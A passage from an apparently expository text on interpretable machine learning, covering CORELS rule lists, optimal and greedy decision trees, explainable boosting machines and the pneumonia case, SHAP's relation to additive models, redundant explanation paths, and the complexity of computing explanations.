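over all whole-number weights within a fixed range. The user can add conditions, for example that the scorecard may use one of two features but not both. Whole numbers make the problem harder, because the program can't slide gradually towards the best weights. SLIM passes it to a solver for integer programs, which took under ten minutes on a dataset of 1,922 cases.

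Fitting an ordinary model and rounding its weights is easier, but the result may be far from the best scorecard of its size. Angelino and colleagues examined one such scorecard for New York police, which estimates whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon has one. Its designers started with a regression on 7,705 variables, cut these to 98, kept the three with the largest weights and rounded those weights to 3, 1 and 1. At a threshold of one point, officers would have searched more than 30% of the people in the data. With an optimised rule list, they would have found a similar share of the weapons by searching well under 25%. Some of the optimised lists also used the location of the stop, so optimisation may not account for the whole difference.

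Symbolic regression searches for the form of a formula as well as its coefficients. A program such as PySR tries expressions built from operations like addition, multiplication and division, balancing how well they fit the data against their length. Given people's weights, heights and body mass indices, it could find weight / height², a formula with two features and no fitted coefficients. A linear model could only approximate this relationship. The drawback is that there are many possible expressions, and the program has to test each candidate against the data.

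### Proving that no better rule list exists

A rule list ends with a default prediction for the cases that none of its rules match. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), the algorithm that Angelino and colleagues developed, finds the list that minimises

R = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

CORELS chooses from a fixed pool of candidate rules. A pool of 122 candidates yields about 25 billion ordered lists of up to five rules. CORELS avoids scoring most of them by using branch-and-bound, which builds lists from the top, one rule at a time, and discards a partial list as soon as no continuation of it could beat the best list found so far.

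This works because mistakes near the top of a list are permanent. Later rules apply only to cases that the earlier rules did not match, so they cannot correct an earlier rule's errors. For any beginning of a list, let

b = share of cases its rules misclassify + λ × number of its rules

Every list with this beginning makes at least these mistakes and has at least this many rules, so its R is at least b. If b is at least as high as the R of the best list found so far, CORELS can discard all of these lists.

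Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans and sets λ to 0.01. The best list so far has two rules and misclassifies 100 loans, so its R is 0.1 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.12. CORELS then checks lists that begin "if income is under 30,000, predict default". This rule matches 300 borrowers, of whom 115 repaid, so b is 0.115 + 0.01 = 0.125. That is above 0.12, so no list with this beginning can be the best. With 122 candidate rules, this comparison eliminates more than 200 million five-rule lists, along with all the shorter and longer lists that begin the same way.

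If only 104 of the 300 had repaid, b would be 0.114, and the list with just this rule and a default could still be the best, so CORELS would have to score it. But adding any further rule would raise b to at least 0.124, which means CORELS could still discard all the longer lists.

Angelino and colleagues proved several more shortcuts:

- Every rule in an optimal list must decide at least a share λ of the cases, here ten loans. Otherwise, deleting the rule would save more in size than it could cost in errors.
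- No optimal list has more than 1/(2λ) rules, here 50, because a default prediction alone is wrong for at most half of the cases.
- Two beginnings that contain the same rules in a different order leave the same cases for later rules, so CORELS keeps only the more accurate one.
- If two borrowers have identical features but only one repaid, every model is wrong about one of them. CORELS adds such unavoidable errors to b.

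When no beginnings remain, CORELS has scored or ruled out every possible list, which proves that the best list it found is optimal. On a dataset about re-arrest with 122 candidate rules, CORELS examined 28 million beginnings in about 36 seconds on a laptop. Scoring every list of up to five rules would take nine hours, and scoring every list of up to ten would take 21 million years. CORELS usually found the best list within about a second and spent the rest of the time on the proof. Without the last shortcut, it ran more than 180 times as long and ran out of memory before finishing.

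The proof covers only the training data, the chosen λ and the pool of candidate rules. A different list may do better on new cases, or if it uses a rule outside the pool. Angelino and colleagues expect the proof to become difficult when many relevant features are strongly correlated, because the algorithm then cannot easily exclude large groups of lists.

### Predicting re-arrest with three rules

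COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, and its questionnaire has more than 130 questions. The news organisation ProPublica published the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, along with their later records. Angelino and colleagues used 6,907 of these cases to test whether a short rule list could do as well as COMPAS. The task was to predict which defendants would be charged with a new crime within two years, and 46% of them were.

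They ran CORELS ten times, each time training it on nine tenths of the data and testing it on the rest. With λ at 0.005, a rule had to correct roughly 31 errors to be worth adding. In seven of the ten runs, the result was this list or one very similar to it:

1. If the person is 18–20 years old and male, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
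3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

Over the ten runs, the lists were right for 66.5% of the test cases on average, and COMPAS for 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of re-arrest. Each varied in accuracy by nearly two percentage points between runs, so the difference means little. Neither is very accurate, since predicting no re-arrest for everyone would be right for 54% of cases. Angelino and colleagues also found no significant advantage for more complex methods such as random forests, but this is only one dataset and doesn't establish whether small models generally lose accuracy.

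Anyone can apply the list without a calculator and see why it gives its answer. A 19-year-old man with a clean record gets a prediction of re-arrest, while a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences does not. A reader may well find this unfair and can object to the first rule specifically. People make mistakes when they calculate scores by hand. Angelino and colleagues report errors in serious criminal trials even with the Public Safety Assessment, a fully public score with nine factors.

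The rule list wrongly predicts re-arrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones, as does COMPAS, which ProPublica criticised for this disparity. The list uses only age, sex and prior offences, so Angelino and colleagues could suggest a reason: Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer criminal records. They conclude only that the list's fairness is much easier to debate.

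### Greedy and optimal trees

*ML Interpretability* (Räz, 2022) describes how CART (classification and regression trees), a standard method since 1984, builds a decision tree one split at a time. The program tries every feature and threshold, picks the split that most reduces the error, and repeats this in each of the two resulting groups. When the tree reaches a set size, the program prunes it by collapsing branches that add too little accuracy for their size. The method is called greedy because it takes the largest immediate gain and never reconsiders an earlier split. Like CART, most programs that build decision trees do not search for the best tree.

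A greedy program can miss a small tree whose splits are useful only in combination. Suppose borrowers get paid either weekly or monthly and repay either weekly or monthly, all four combinations are equally common, and a loan fails exactly when the two schedules differ. A tree that splits on both schedules has four leaves and makes no mistakes. But splitting on either schedule alone leaves two groups in which half of the loans fail, so neither split improves prediction by itself. If the borrower's age happens to be slightly related to default, CART splits on age first. The tree then needs to split on both schedules within each age group, which makes eight leaves, and the program may not find those splits at all.

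Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, object that users of greedy methods can't tell how far their tree is from the best one. Their algorithm, GOSDT, minimises error plus λ times the number of leaves. Like CORELS, it discards partial models whose lower bound is too high. It also optimises the two branches below a question separately. Asking about income and then late payments can lead to the same group of borrowers as asking in the opposite order, and GOSDT solves the problem for that group only once. The search ends when the lower bound meets the score of the best tree found. *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022) extends the approach to trees that predict numbers.

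Shortcuts that seem harmless can invalidate a proof that a model is optimal. Some programs, for example, save time by never placing a threshold between two neighbouring cases with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees also predict new cases better. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) finds that optimal trees are smaller and more accurate on average than greedy ones if the user tunes settings such as the size limit. Part of their advantage comes from optimising accuracy directly, whereas greedy methods often optimise a substitute such as the Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the groups are. The study also finds that the advantage persists with more data and that optimal trees are no more prone to overfitting (fitting chance patterns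 in the training data), contrary to common suspicions.

### Additive models and the pneumonia case

An additive model replaces each weight of a linear model with a curve:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For example, the effect of income might rise steeply up to 40,000 and then level off. Each curve depends on only one feature, so a reader can study the plots one at a time. For a yes-or-no outcome, a fixed function converts the score into a probability.

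The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine. As *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes, the training program grows a shallow decision tree that uses only the first feature, then another that uses only the second, and so on, with each tree correcting some of the remaining error. It repeats this cycle for many rounds. Trees that use only income add up to a single function of income, so the program can merge them into one curve. The curves describe the model exactly, even if thousands of trees went into them. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) explains that the program also shifts each curve so that it averages zero over the data. Otherwise, different sets of curves could give the same predictions, for example if five points were added to one curve and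 subtracted from another.

The program can add interactions as functions of two features, which it displays as heat maps. These cause a similar ambiguity. In the model 10a + 20b + 30ab, where a stands for a permanent job and b for savings, the interaction seems to be worth 30 points. If all four combinations are equally common, the same model is also

22.5 ± 12.5 for the job ± 17.5 for savings ± 7.5 for the pair

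where the first two signs are plus if the applicant has the feature, and the last is plus if the applicant has both or neither. Both versions give 60, 20, 10 and 0, but the interaction looks much smaller in the second. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) notes that without a rule to settle this, an effect can move freely between a feature's own curve and its heat maps. Explainable boosting machines use a step called purification, which assigns as much as possible to the single-feature curves and so selects the second version. A curve in such a model is therefore exact, but its shape depends partly on a convention and on which combinations are common in the data.

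The most famous use of additive models concerns pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

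Another team member's method produced readable rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home, where their risk was much higher. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it but did not know what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression, in which they could simply change the weight for asthma.

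Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with interactions on one of the project's datasets, which contained 14,199 patients and 46 features. The plot for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the plots for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got care sooner. An expert can correct such a model by deleting or redrawing a curve. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest and the 0.843 of logistic regression, so on this dataset using a readable model did not reduce accuracy.

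Testing on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model scores higher on the test set for learning that asthma lowers risk. He considers the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under current care, but says it needs repair before it is used to guide treatment.

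The case also shows the limits of using a readable model to learn about another model. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference talk about the project, the rules from the 1990s included nothing about chest pain or heart disease, although the neural network had probably learned those patterns too. The researchers discovered these patterns only when they saw the additive model's plots.

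### What counts as small

The pneumonia model has 56 curves and heat maps. A doctor can check each of them, so it is decomposable in Lipton's sense, but few people could keep all 56 in mind. Whether it counts as small depends on the measure:

| Model | Features used | Parts | Steps for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest list | 3 | 3 rules and a default | 1 to 3 rules |
| Balanced tree with eight leaves | 3 to 7 | 8 leaves | 3 questions |
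| One-sided tree with eight leaves | up to 7 | 8 leaves | 1 to 7 questions |
| Pneumonia model | 46 | 56 curves and heat maps | 56 values to look up and add |

The two trees have the same number of leaves, and the balanced one has the smaller maximum depth. But if each question in the one-sided tree settles half of the remaining cases, the average case needs only about two questions, compared with three in the balanced tree. In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) criticise existing algorithms for optimising the number of leaves while ignoring the shape of the tree. In medicine, for instance, it may matter most to identify high-risk patients after very few questions, even if low-risk patients take longer.

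Babbar and colleagues penalise branching instead of leaves. They measure branching by counting the questions for which both answers lead to another question, so the one-sided tree scores 0 and the balanced one scores 3. Since a one-sided tree of any length would score 0, they also have to limit the depth and require a minimum number of cases in each leaf. They add a "falling" constraint that requires the predicted risk of the leaves along a path to decrease from top to bottom. In their experiments, the resulting trees needed fewer questions for positive cases than other methods did, at similar or better accuracy.

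Räz argues that even a single method can have more than one kind of simplicity. He contrasts linear models, where a change in a feature has the same effect everywhere, with trees, which people understand by seeing how the questions divide the cases into groups. Knowing how a tree behaves in one group reveals nothing about the others. His main example is MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines), which combines the two. It builds a formula from hinge functions, such as max(0, income − 40,000), which is zero up to an income of 40,000, called the knot, and rises in a straight line after it. The method adds hinges and products of hinges one pair at a time, then removes those that contribute least.

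To decide when to stop removing terms, MARS weighs the fit against a complexity score of the form

number of terms + c × number of knots

A linear model's size depends on its number of terms, while knots divide up the range of a feature, as the splits of a tree do. The score adds the number of terms to c times the number of knots, and a lower score means a simpler model. Suppose one model has six terms and three knots, and another has four of each. If c is 1, their scores are 9 and 8, so the second is simpler. If c is 3, their scores are 15 and 16, so the first is simpler. Users can choose the value of c that leads to the best predictions, but Räz points out that no theory determines how much weight a knot should have relative to a term. The choice is pragmatic, and it partly determines whether the final model is more like a linear formula or a tree.

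Räz also lists four things that affect how interpretable a model is: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how non-linear its curves are, and the degree of its interactions. He sees no consistent way to combine them into a score. For example, a rule that forbids interactions among more than two features would exclude many small trees that people find easy to read. The penalty λ × size therefore makes parsimony precise only after someone has decided what counts as size.

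### Comparing the methods

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, published in January 2026, is the largest comparison of these methods so far. It tested twelve methods, nine for regression (predicting a number) and seven for classification, with four used for both. The data came from a public benchmark collection. After removing synthetic datasets, the researchers had 137 datasets for regression and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. They split each dataset into training, validation and test data in four different ways and tried up to 50 settings per method, which required more than 700,000 training runs.

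Explainable boosting machines ranked first among the regression methods. Symbolic regression, a neural version of additive models called IGANN, and the lasso applied to squares and products of features formed the next group. Ordinary linear models, the plain lasso, decision trees and nearest-neighbour prediction came last. The scores themselves, as opposed to the ranks, did not differ significantly between explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression. Symbolic regression did especially well on small datasets and relatively worse on large ones. Its formulas stayed short however much data it had, so the researchers suspect that its penalty on length was too strict.

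In classification, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, was clearly worst, but the other methods were too close to rank. The researchers also tried to use properties of the dataset, such as its size and how close it was to linear, to predict which of two methods would do better. This worked for most pairs in regression but hardly ever in classification, where they advise users to try several methods.

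In the benchmark, GOSDT's trees had significantly fewer nodes than those of the ordinary greedy program, but they took about a hundred times as long to train and were slightly less accurate. This seems to conflict with *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, but the two studies used different data, and the benchmark limited the time for training and tuning, which may have hurt the slower method more. Sparse models are slow to build when the method has to search through discrete structures such as trees and formulas. The lasso avoids that search. It was among the fastest methods, used far fewer weights than ordinary linear regression and predicted about equally well.

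The benchmark compares interpretable methods only with each other, not with random forests, ordinary boosted trees or standard neural networks, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy people give up by choosing an interpretable model. Its definition of "interpretable" is broad enough to include nearest-neighbour prediction, which finds the most similar past cases and copies their outcomes. This method has to store the entire training set, so it is not parsimonious. The researchers compared model size only within each family of models, counting non-zero weights for linear models and nodes for trees, because they knew of no fair way to compare a tree with a formula.

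### Small models of large ones

An organisation that wants to keep its black box can use these methods to build a surrogate, a small model fitted to the black box's predictions instead of the true outcomes, as in Rudin's example of the bank. A lender could run its thousand trees on 10,000 applicants, record the decisions and fit a tree with eight leaves to them. It could also generate unlimited artificial applicants, since the black box can label them. This tree would be a surrogate for the whole model, unlike LIME's explanations, which approximate the model only near a single case.

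The quality of a surrogate depends on its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match those of the black box on cases that were not used to fit it. For decisions, the usual measure is the share of cases on which the two agree. For numerical scores, it is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between the two models) / (sum of squared differences between the black box's scores and their average)

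R² is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every score and 0 if it does no better than always giving the average.

High agreement can be misleading. If the thousand trees approve 90% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 90% and explains none of the refusals. Reporting fidelity separately for approved and refused applicants would reveal this. Fidelity also depends on the cases chosen for the test, so a surrogate that matches the black box on last year's applicants may not match it on a new group. Even perfect fidelity would not show that the two models use the same features, as Rudin's example of race and criminal history illustrates.

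Fidelity is also different from accuracy. CORELS fitted the three-rule list to re-arrests, not to COMPAS scores, so the list is not a surrogate for COMPAS even though it is about as accurate. Two yes-or-no predictors that are right 66.5% and 66.0% of the time could agree on anywhere from 32.5% to 99.5% of cases. The list could replace COMPAS in court without losing accuracy on these data, but it can't explain why COMPAS gave a particular defendant a high score.

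## Where the two criteria agree and where they come apart

For additive models without interactions, attribution and readable models give the same numbers, although researchers often present them as competing approaches. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that the SHAP scores of such a model are the heights of its curves, measured from their averages. The agreement ends once features interact or there are too many for a person to keep in mind.

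### When SHAP scores recover the model

The score of such a model is a constant plus the height of one curve, fᵢ, for each feature. Suppose SHAP uses the marginal rule, which fills in absent features from random cases. While income is absent, its curve adds its average height to the expected score. Once income is present, the curve adds its height at the applicant's actual income. The change is the same whichever other features are present, because no other curve depends on income. A Shapley value averages this change over all orders, so it equals

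φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ

Explainable boosting machines shift each feature's curve to average zero, so the feature's SHAP score is the height shown on its plot.

The marginal rule gives this result however strongly the features are correlated. The conditional rule, which takes replacements only from cases that match the present features, gives it only if the features are independent. For example, in the additive model 25a + 35b, let a stand for a permanent job and b for savings. Suppose half of past applicants had both and the rest had neither. For an applicant with both, the marginal scores are 12.5 and 17.5, which match the model's two terms, while the conditional scores are 15 each, even though the two weights differ.

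Bordt and von Luxburg also tested the result with ordinary software. They trained an additive model on data about Americans' commutes and plotted its curve for one feature, a code for the area where a person works. They then ran the default version of Kernel SHAP, which only approximates Shapley values, on people in the test data, and the feature's scores lay almost exactly on the curve. The curve was a step function, which is flat except where it jumps, so a method based on gradients would have given the feature a score of zero almost everywhere. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that Shapley values do not depend on how the model behaves near a case, although many people describe them as local approximations.

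### Adding interactions

The theorem also covers models with interactions if the explanation includes scores for groups of features. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which assign a score to every group of up to n features. If a model has interactions among at most n features, these scores recover its terms under the same condition on the value function, as do the Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap indices of order n.

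For the model 10a + 20b + 30ab, with all four combinations of job and savings equally common, the scores of order two are the same terms that purification gives. An applicant with both gets 12.5 for the job, 17.5 for the savings and 7.5 for the pair. Ordinary Shapley values divide the pair's score equally between the two features. In general,

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ × (sum of the pair terms that include i) + ⅓ × (sum of the triple terms that include i) + …

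This is why the job's SHAP score in this model is 16.25 with savings (12.5 plus half of 7.5) and 8.75 without (12.5 minus half of 7.5). When a plot of a feature's SHAP scores shows points scattered around a curve, the scatter comes from such shares.

Every model is an additive model if interactions among all its features are allowed, so scores for every group of features can reproduce any model exactly. But a model with ten features has 1,023 such groups, and one with twenty has more than a million, so a complete attribution can have too many terms for anyone to read.

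### What one explanation reveals about the rest of the model

Even when the scores match the model's terms, how much a reader can learn from one explanation depends on the type of model. In the first lender's formula, the refused applicant's three late payments accounted for −20, compared with an average of one late payment. Someone who knows that the formula is linear can work out all of it from this applicant's explanation. Dividing −20 by the two extra late payments gives the weight of −10. The same method gives the weights for income and years in the job, and the average score then gives the constant.

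Räz calls this local-to-global inference, and it works because a linear model behaves the same way everywhere. An additive model with curves allows less of it, because one explanation gives only one point on each curve and the reader needs many explanations to trace the curves. The reader can combine points from different people, since each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other features. A tree allows no such inference, because the path to one leaf contains no information about the outputs at the other leaves.

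### A sum of 500 features

Linear models are the best case for attribution because local explanations extend to the whole model, but they can still be large. Suppose a lender's score is a weighted sum of 500 features. Software can divide any prediction exactly among them, with no sampling error and no interactions between features to divide up. Working out a score by hand would take 500 multiplications and 500 additions, or almost three hours at ten seconds per operation.

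The sum of 500 features meets the attribution criterion perfectly but fails the parsimony criterion. The list of contributions is as long as the formula, and shortening it can mislead. Suppose one applicant's largest contribution is −10 and the other 499 are +0.04 each. The small contributions add up to almost +20, so the applicant scores about 10 points above average, but a report that showed only the −10 would suggest a score below average.

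### Exclusive-or

A model can be simple even when its output is not a sum of separate contributions from each feature. Exclusive-or is a function of two bits that outputs 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. It fits in one line and is easy to apply at a glance, but it cannot be written as a function of the first bit plus a function of the second. In any such sum, the outputs for (1,0) and (0,1) add up to the same total as those for (0,0) and (1,1), but for exclusive-or these totals are 2 and 0.

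To calculate its Shapley scores, suppose that both bits are fair and independent. The value of a set of bits is then the average output over all cases that match them, as in *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024). Knowing one bit does not help predict the output, because the other bit is equally likely to match it or differ from it.

| | Case (1,0) | Case (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average output with neither bit known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
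| Average output with only the first bit known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average output with only the second bit known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with both bits known | 1 | 0 |
| Change when the first bit comes first | 0 | 0 |
| Change when the first bit comes second | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Score of the first bit | +0.25 | −0.25 |

By symmetry, the second bit gets the same score as the first. The first bit is 1 in both cases, but its score is positive in one and negative in the other. Both scores are correct, but neither is enough to work out the rule. They also don't measure the effect of changing a bit, since flipping either bit always changes the output by 1. Averaging the absolute scores over all four cases gives 0.25 for each bit, which shows only that the bits matter equally.

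Second-order scores do better. They give 0 to each bit and give the pair +0.5 when the bits differ and −0.5 when they match. A reader who sees both cases could work out the rule, although reading the rule itself would be quicker.

For larger versions of exclusive-or, even the higher-order scores are hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to estimate them for checkerboard functions, which alternate between 0 and 1 in several dimensions. With three interacting features, the estimates were accurate given enough samples. With seven, they could detect the interaction but could not measure it precisely with any reasonable number of samples, and estimates from too few samples showed nonexistent effects for smaller groups of features.

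The length of a rule also depends on the language it is written in. The rule "output 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1" extends exclusive-or to ten bits in one line, but a decision tree for it needs 1,024 leaves. Bordt and von Luxburg give a similar example from practice. The nearest-neighbour classifiers they trained had very strong interactions, which make a model hard to describe feature by feature, but an analyst can still explain a decision by describing the method and showing the few past cases behind it.

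### Why small trees still need explaining

A small decision tree seems to satisfy both criteria, since a reader can take in the whole tree and explain any prediction by its path, but the path may include features that the prediction does not need. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) illustrate this in *On Explaining Decision Trees* with the function "a or b", which outputs 1 if at least one of two bits is 1. A tree for this function might test a first, then test b only if a is 0. For the case (0,1), the path is "a = 0 and b = 1". But when b is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of a.

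A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are, and b = 1 is one. The full path is also a sufficient reason, but it is reducible because it remains sufficient without a. Testing b first would only move this redundancy to the case (1,0).

SHAP gives a third explanation. If both bits are fair and independent, the scores for (0,1) are −0.125 for a and +0.375 for b. The score for a is negative because a = 0 makes an output of 1 less likely when b is unknown. All three explanations are true of the same three-leaf tree. The path describes how the tree reached its output, the sufficient reason gives the values that guarantee that output, and the SHAP scores measure the average change in the expected output as each bit becomes known.

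Almost all the conditions on a decision tree's path can be unnecessary. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved this in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* for the function that outputs 1 if any of m features is 1. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of twenty warning signs. Whichever sign the tree tests first, applicants who have it are refused, and the rest are checked for the other nineteen in the same way. One path therefore tests all twenty signs. For an applicant who has only the last sign, the explanation taken from this path would list nineteen absent signs and one present sign, although the last sign alone was enough. Every tree that computes this rule exactly has such a path, because some sign is last in any order.

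Pruning cannot help, because every leaf of this tree is necessary. The problem arises because a tree must sort every case into exactly one leaf, so it has to separate applicants with only the last sign from those who also have an earlier one, even though it refuses them all. Izza and colleagues proved that a tree avoids the problem only if every path is an irreducible sufficient reason, and they argue that few functions allow this. Exclusive-or does, because its tree has four paths that each test both bits, and neither bit can be dropped from any path.

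Rule lists can have the same problem, as Izza and colleagues conjectured. In the re-arrest list that CORELS found, the third rule applies to people with more than three prior offences who do not match the first two rules. All three rules predict re-arrest, so having more than three prior offences is sufficient for that prediction, although a full account of it would also include the failure to match the first two rules.

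### How common the redundancy is

In 2020, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets using two programs: Interpretable AI, a commercial program that optimises its trees, and ITI, an older program that builds them incrementally. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one unneeded feature. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible inputs, respectively. The share of people affected could be higher or lower, because real cases are not spread evenly over the possible inputs. The share of paths with an unneeded feature varied greatly between datasets, from zero in some trees to more than 85% in others.

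The 2022 work adds four trees made by GOSDT and its predecessor OSDT, which search for provably optimal sparse trees. The trees had only five to nine leaves each, but 55% to 75% of the paths in each tree were redundant. On average, 31% to 43% of the features in those redundant paths were unneeded, depending on the tree. The worst path tested five features when two were enough. In the tree that predicted re-arrest from the COMPAS data, three of the five paths were redundant, and one in three features in each of these was unneeded. Four trees are too few for a reliable average, but they show that a provably optimal tree can still have redundant paths. GOSDT minimises the number of errors and leaves, and neither measures how many conditions a single explanation needs.

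Izza and colleagues found at least one redundant path in each of 24 example trees from textbooks and articles. The redundancy was much greater in large trees. One tree for thyroid disease had a path of length 40, for which five or six features were sufficient.

A program can easily remove the unneeded features from a path. It lets each feature in turn take any value and checks whether the tree could then reach a leaf with a different output while the remaining conditions still hold. If it could, the program keeps the feature; otherwise, it drops it. For a tree that outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if features 3 and 4 are, the case (1,0,1,1) may follow a path that tests all four. The program keeps only features 3 and 4. In the experiments, this took an average of 0.06 seconds for an entire Interpretable AI tree, whereas training took about 70 seconds.

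A sufficient reason must guarantee the prediction for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. If nobody has savings without a job, a sufficient reason may still list the job to rule out such a person, which makes it longer than it needs to be for real applicants. Izza and colleagues describe a version of their method that lets users exclude impossible combinations with logical rules.

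Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means having short explanations, people should not regard decision trees as interpretable. This seems too strong when someone has the whole tree. Anyone looking at the tree for "a or b" can see that both values of a can lead to 1. The objection is more serious when an applicant receives only their path through the tree, because nothing in it shows which conditions mattered. The applicant with one warning sign could not tell that the nineteen absent ones were irrelevant.

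### Irreducible and smallest reasons

The program that shortens paths finds an irreducible reason, from which nothing more can be dropped, but this is not always the smallest reason. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a permanent job, or who has both savings and a guarantor. An applicant with all three has two irreducible reasons: the job alone, and the savings together with the guarantor. A program that starts with all three and drops the job first must keep the other two, while one that drops the savings first ends with the job alone.

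Finding an irreducible reason is easy for trees, since the program needs to test each feature only once. Finding the smallest is NP-hard, because the program may have to compare a huge number of combinations. A single case can have exponentially many irreducible reasons. For example, suppose a model with 500 yes-or-no features outputs 1 when at least 250 of them are 1. If all 500 are 1, any 250 of them form an irreducible reason, so there are about 10¹⁴⁹ irreducible reasons. These are all the same size, but in a tree they can differ in size, and a program that has found one may have no quick way to tell whether a smaller one exists.

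### Interpretability as computational cost

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used such differences to define interpretability. For a given question, they call one type of model more interpretable than another if the question belongs to a lower complexity class for the first type. One of their examples is a journal that uses a model to reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or for a sufficient reason for the rejection, such as the paper having more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. A third question is how many papers with certain properties the model accepts.

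These questions concern a single case or a partial description of one. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, added global versions. A global sufficient set is a set of features whose values fix the model's decision in every case, whatever values the other features take. For the lender with twenty warning signs, this set contains all twenty, even though a single sign can be a sufficient reason to refuse one applicant.

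The table combines both works' results for models that make yes-or-no decisions from yes-or-no features. "Easy" means an algorithm can always finish in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no such algorithm exists unless widely held assumptions in computer science are wrong.

| Task | Trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
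|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest changes that would alter a decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Check a sufficient reason for one case | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason for one case | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Check a global sufficient set | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Find the smallest global sufficient set | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Count the cases with given values that get a "yes" | Easy | Hard | Hard |

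The local tasks are easy for a linear classifier because its features do not interact in the score. Suppose a lender gives 5 points for a permanent job, 3 for savings, 1 for a guarantor and 1 for a long stay at one address, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant with all four has 10 points, 5 more than necessary. A program can drop features one at a time, starting with those worth the fewest points, as long as the applicant loses no more than 5 points in total. It drops the address, the guarantor and the savings, which leaves the job as the smallest sufficient reason. With 500 features, it would only need to sort 500 numbers.

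The global task is harder because a feature can have a weight and still never affect a decision. Suppose four features are worth 4, 6, 10 and 1 points, and the lender approves anyone with at least 13. The last feature matters only to someone who has exactly 12 points from the others, but no combination of 4, 6 and 10 adds up to 12. With 500 features, a program has to find out whether the sum of some combination of weights falls in a narrow range. This is a form of the subset-sum problem, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. The global task is in the same complexity class for linear classifiers as for neural networks.

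Trees show the opposite pattern. The smallest sufficient reason for one case is hard to find because the case can have many irreducible reasons. Bassan and colleagues proved that there is only one irreducible global set, which consists of all the features that affect the decision in at least one case. A program can therefore try dropping features in any order and always reach this set, which must also be the smallest. Checking whether a feature can be dropped is easy for a tree because the program only has to compare pairs of leaves.

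The result for linear classifiers is compatible with Räz's local-to-global inference, although the two seem to conflict. Räz is describing the score, while the proofs concern the decision the lender makes by applying a threshold to that score. One more point always raises the score by one, but it changes the decision only for applicants just below the threshold.

### Scores and decisions

A threshold also limits the agreement between SHAP and additive models. Suppose the lender's score adds 25 points for a job and 35 for savings, and the lender approves applicants who reach 60. The score has no interaction, but the decision does, because an applicant needs both a job and savings. If all four combinations are equally common, an applicant with both has SHAP values of 12.5 for the job and 17.5 for savings when SHAP explains the score. When it explains the decision, with approval counted as 1,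 both values are 0.375. These values are correct, but they no longer reflect the formula's unequal weights.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, proved that if the features are independent, the threshold also makes SHAP values much harder to compute. Computing them for an additive model's score takes polynomial time if each feature has only a few possible values, or if the curves are splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces). Computing them for the decision is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. A program can no longer treat each curve separately, because whether one feature tips the decision depends on the total of all the others.

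A program can still compute the scores in reasonable time if the features have few possible values and the user rounds the weights, because it can then keep a table of the totals that the features can reach. Scorecards with small whole-number weights already meet these conditions.

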